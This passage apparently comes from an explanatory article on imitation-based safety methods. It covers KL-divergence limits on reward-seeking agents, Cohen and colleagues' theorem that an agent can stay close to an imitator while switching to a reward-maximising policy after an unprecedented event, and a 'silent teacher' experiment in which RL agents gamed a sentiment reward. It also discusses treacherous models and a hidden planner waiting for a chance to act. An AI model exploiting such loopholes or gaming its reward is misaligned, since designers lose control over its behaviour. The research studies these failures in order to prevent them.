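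Another commenter thought this drift was manageable, because more rounds are like a longer period of imitation, and the designers can compensate by lowering α and accepting more queries. The commenter thought realizability was a harder problem, since after enough rounds the team becomes too complex to model exactly.

Even perfect copies might not be enough. Christiano thought his tree of simulated people would probably not be aligned with human interests, even with unlimited computing power.

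### A limit on a reward-seeking agent

The company could instead train an agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every sale. The agent might find better sales methods than the representative's, but it might also learn to make false promises because they increase sales. A common precaution is to limit the KL divergence between the agent and a "base policy" that behaves acceptably. For language models, the base policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning, when it has only learned to predict text.

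If the base policy takes an action with probability p, the agent uses up ln(1/p) nats of the limit by taking that action with certainty. Nats are the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent can be certain to do something that the base policy would do about once in 22,026 times.

The base policy, however, only imitates the people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2025) shows that an agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people. An agent that exactly copies an ordinary Bayesian imitator uses none of its budget, but if the imitator sometimes does something the representative never would, the agent's divergence from her is infinite. A reward-seeking agent can do worse, because it can find the imitator's unlikely actions and take them often.

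### Why an ordinary imitator leaves a loophole

Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program as a candidate model, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. For each program, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and then predicts that the demonstrator will do whatever earns the most reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two programs. If the change adds Δ bits, the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the weight when E occurs.

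At that point, the agent can switch to a nearly optimal policy for the rest of its life, at a total cost of at most

ln 2 × Δ nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward function, v is the expected reward that the agent aims for, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.)

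If Δ is 100 bits, the whole change adds at most about 69 nats of divergence from the base policy, however long the agent runs. An allowance of 0.01 nats per word would cover this after about 7,000 words. The agent can imitate the base policy until E happens, which adds no divergence, and then use all the allowance it has accumulated. The formula doesn't include the demonstrator's real policy, so the bound is the same even if she would never behave that way.

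The agent can keep the term K(vξ) small, even though the probability of a long history is a tiny number with many digits. It can choose v so that the product vξ is a simple number, such as a power of 1/2, and still get at least half of the best possible reward. It then has to specify only the exponent, which takes a few dozen bits for a history that contains a million bits of information. A few more bits bring the reward to within 1% of the best.

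More training data hardly helps. With more data, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe, but Proposition 2 of the paper shows that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the clock, since every time step is a new event and some very distant ones have short descriptions, such as "step 10^(10^10)".

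The theorem shows that if the most rewarding behaviour is harmful, there is a harmful policy that incurs little penalty. An agent would still have to find that policy, and nobody can run the theorem's ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model.

### The silent teacher

In the experiment, the agent plays a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B plays the student and is also the teacher's base policy. After each of the student's replies, another program rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that rating is the teacher's reward. A conversation lasts 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The teacher's KL budget for the whole conversation is fixed at either 10 or 20 nats.

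The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early to get both sides to stay silent, which then took little more to maintain. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't make every reply empty, but it used almost the whole budget trying and had moderate success.

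Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher behaved better.

| Comparison | First teacher better | Second teacher better |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy and 10 nats | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Base policy and 20 nats | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 17.7% |

Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher that stayed within 10 nats of the imitation was more than 10 nats away from human behaviour. They didn't measure the distance from human behaviour, so this conclusion depends on their guess about real teachers.

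They also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens without changing the total budget. This halved the budget per token, but silence was about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Designers who set a limit per token may therefore allow more misbehaviour than they realise.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's policies are simple because they earn the most reward, whereas silence probably earns the most reward but is simple for other reasons. The results come from only six trained agents, three for each budget, and Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Mixtral is far weaker than current models, and they acknowledge that both the model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly.

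### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

Their proposed remedy is to use the conservative Bayesian imitator as the base policy. While the true model is in the top set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A smaller probability in the base policy can only increase the KL divergence, so

KL(agent‖demonstrator) ≤ KL(agent‖conservative imitator)

Any agent within 10 nats of the conservative imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If she would never take an action, the imitator gives it a probability of 0, so no agent within a finite number of nats of the imitator can take it. The conservative imitator rules out anything she might never do, whereas an ordinary imitator rules out an action only if it is certain that she would never take it. This is why Cohen and colleagues change "wouldn't" to "mightn't".

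The budget still has to be small if the dangerous action is merely unlikely. Suppose the demonstrator takes it once in a billion times. A budget of about 9.7 nats allows the agent to take it half the time, even if the base policy imitates her perfectly.

Caution also means that even ordinary actions use up the agent's budget. Because the conservative imitator's probabilities add up to only 1 − θ, an agent that always acts uses at least ln(1/(1 − θ)) nats per step. In the earlier refund example, θ was 0.2 with α = 0.2 and 0.9 with α = 0.05. Each refund therefore uses at least 0.22 or 2.3 nats, respectively, so a budget of 10 nats allows at most 44 refunds in the first case and four in the second. When θ is 1, no budget is enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally by passing the decision to a person.

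The designers still need someone who can answer the imitator's questions, and a list of models that includes the true one. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to approximate the imitator efficiently for a large language model. They consider ensembles a possible step, but are reluctant to endorse them where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They also say that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit what a superhuman intelligence could achieve. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but don't prove that the agent would outperform its demonstrator.

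### An agent that expects the worst

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* plans cautiously, using world models that predict the observations and rewards that follow its actions. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of its top models, which together hold more than a share β of the weight. It then follows the plan for which this lowest expected reward is highest.

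Suppose an agent has two models, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The first predicts a reward of 0.9 for a risky discount and 0.6 for the usual offer, while the second predicts 0 for the discount and 0.5 for the usual offer. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and offers the discount. With β = 0.95, it considers both and makes the usual offer.

A purely pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so this agent sometimes defers to a mentor, who acts in its place. On each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. For example, if the estimate is 0.7, the agent's worst-case reward is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers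 with a probability of 10%. It also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case reward of 0.

The main safety result concerns unprecedented events. For any such event, there is a world model that matches the real world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Past data can't rule this model out, just as they can't rule out the programs that create the loophole for a reward-seeking agent. Here, the same difficulty makes the agent safer, because a pessimist avoids the event in case the model is right. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at most

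(1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the true world model's prior weight and c × w is that of the version with zero reward. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the designers need a β of 0.9999999 to bring this chance down to 1%.

Nobody has to define which events are bad, but this means the agent also avoids harmless new events. The result doesn't protect against kinds of disaster that have happened before. Events that are more complicated to recognise also tend to have a smaller c, so no single β protects against everything.

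In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its chance of deferring goes to zero. It can also earn more than she does, as in a toy example where heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor tosses a fair coin. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. It has to act differently from the mentor to outperform her, so an observer could tell them apart. For complex worlds, Cohen and Hutter have only informal arguments that the agent would do much better than a human mentor. Their performance results also don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up with her.

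### Asking an advisor who never falls into traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) compares her agent with the best possible policy instead of with the advisor who helps it. The agent can delegate any decision to the advisor and watch the advisor's action take effect. The environment can contain traps, which are states that permanently reduce the achievable reward.

The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap. In every state, she must also take the best long-term action with a probability above some fixed ε. She may take mediocre actions most of the time, as long as they are all safe.

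The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor. It regularly draws one according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the advisor never does anything unsafe. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

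If the representative writes the best sales email only one time in ten, the agent can learn to write it every time. The conservative imitator could be at most twice as likely as the representative to write it.

But the assumption about safety has to hold exactly. Suppose the representative makes a ruinous promise in one conversation out of a thousand. Every hypothesis may correctly give her some chance of making it, so the promise passes the check. An agent that wrongly believes the promise is the best action could then make it in every conversation. The conservative imitator would make it in at most two out of a thousand, as long as the true model was in its top set.

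Kosoy proves that the average reward lost falls as the planning horizon, the time over which rewards matter, gets longer. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound on average loss to a tenth and increases the number of delegations about tenfold. The number of hypotheses matters much more. With three actions and ε = 0.1, the bound becomes useful only for horizons beyond about 30 million steps for ten hypotheses and about 60 trillion for 100, ignoring constant factors. The result also applies only to finitely many states, which excludes a representative whose decisions depend on a whole correspondence.

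| System | What the person must be like | What the proof limits | Does it provably outperform the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian imitator | Her policy is on the list | Probability of events that she would rarely cause | No |
| Reward-seeking agent with this imitator as its base policy | Her policy is on the list | KL divergence from her policy | No |
| Pessimistic agent | Her policy is on the list, and she doesn't cause the disaster herself | Chance that the agent causes an unprecedented event | Only in a toy example |
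| Delegative agent | She never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Reward lost compared with the best policy, and number of delegations | Yes, if she is far enough from optimal and the horizon is long enough |

### Is ordinary imitation safe enough?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, so it should be unlikely to take control and let humanity die out. The argument doesn't depend on whether the imitator asks for help, so if it is right, designers might not need one that asks.

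Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary, including the one about simulated aliens who turn a model treacherous. In that argument, the aliens choose an important world at random and broadcast predictions about it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model could choose the world at random without simulating any aliens, and that this should take a shorter program. If so, the treacherous models would have less weight than honest ones, and the conservative imitator would need fewer queries to deal with them. Cohen and Hutter say they have discussed this with Christiano but struggled to reach clarity.

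They also consider a neural network containing a planner with its own goals, which imitates people during training while it waits for a chance to act. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A part that approves everything could do this just as well, so they expect training to gradually remove the planner. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument" and that it partly depends on how the network is built.

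One critic objected to the starting point because no human has ever had the chance to take total control, so there are no data on what people would do with it, and some would surely choose to rule over everyone else. Another reader replied that subjugation is not extinction, and that many imitators would probably exist at once, with none gaining such power overnight. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, but mainly because it seemed unlikely to produce godlike abilities. The case for safety therefore depends partly on the same limit on ability that makes imitation uncompetitive.

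Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to agents that plan over the long term. They consider such agents much more dangerous than imitators and want regulators to treat the two separately. In the silent teacher example, a language model rarely falls silent when it imitates a teacher, but an agent that uses the same model as its base policy can be silent most of the time. A company that adds a reward to a safe imitator therefore can't assume that the result is still safe.

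Another critic argued that a highly capable AI would have to keep learning as it works, as people do on a long project, so some process must keep updating it after training. The conservative imitator keeps learning, but only from the demonstrator's answers. If it also learned from which emails brought in the most sales, it would no longer be a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety would not apply.
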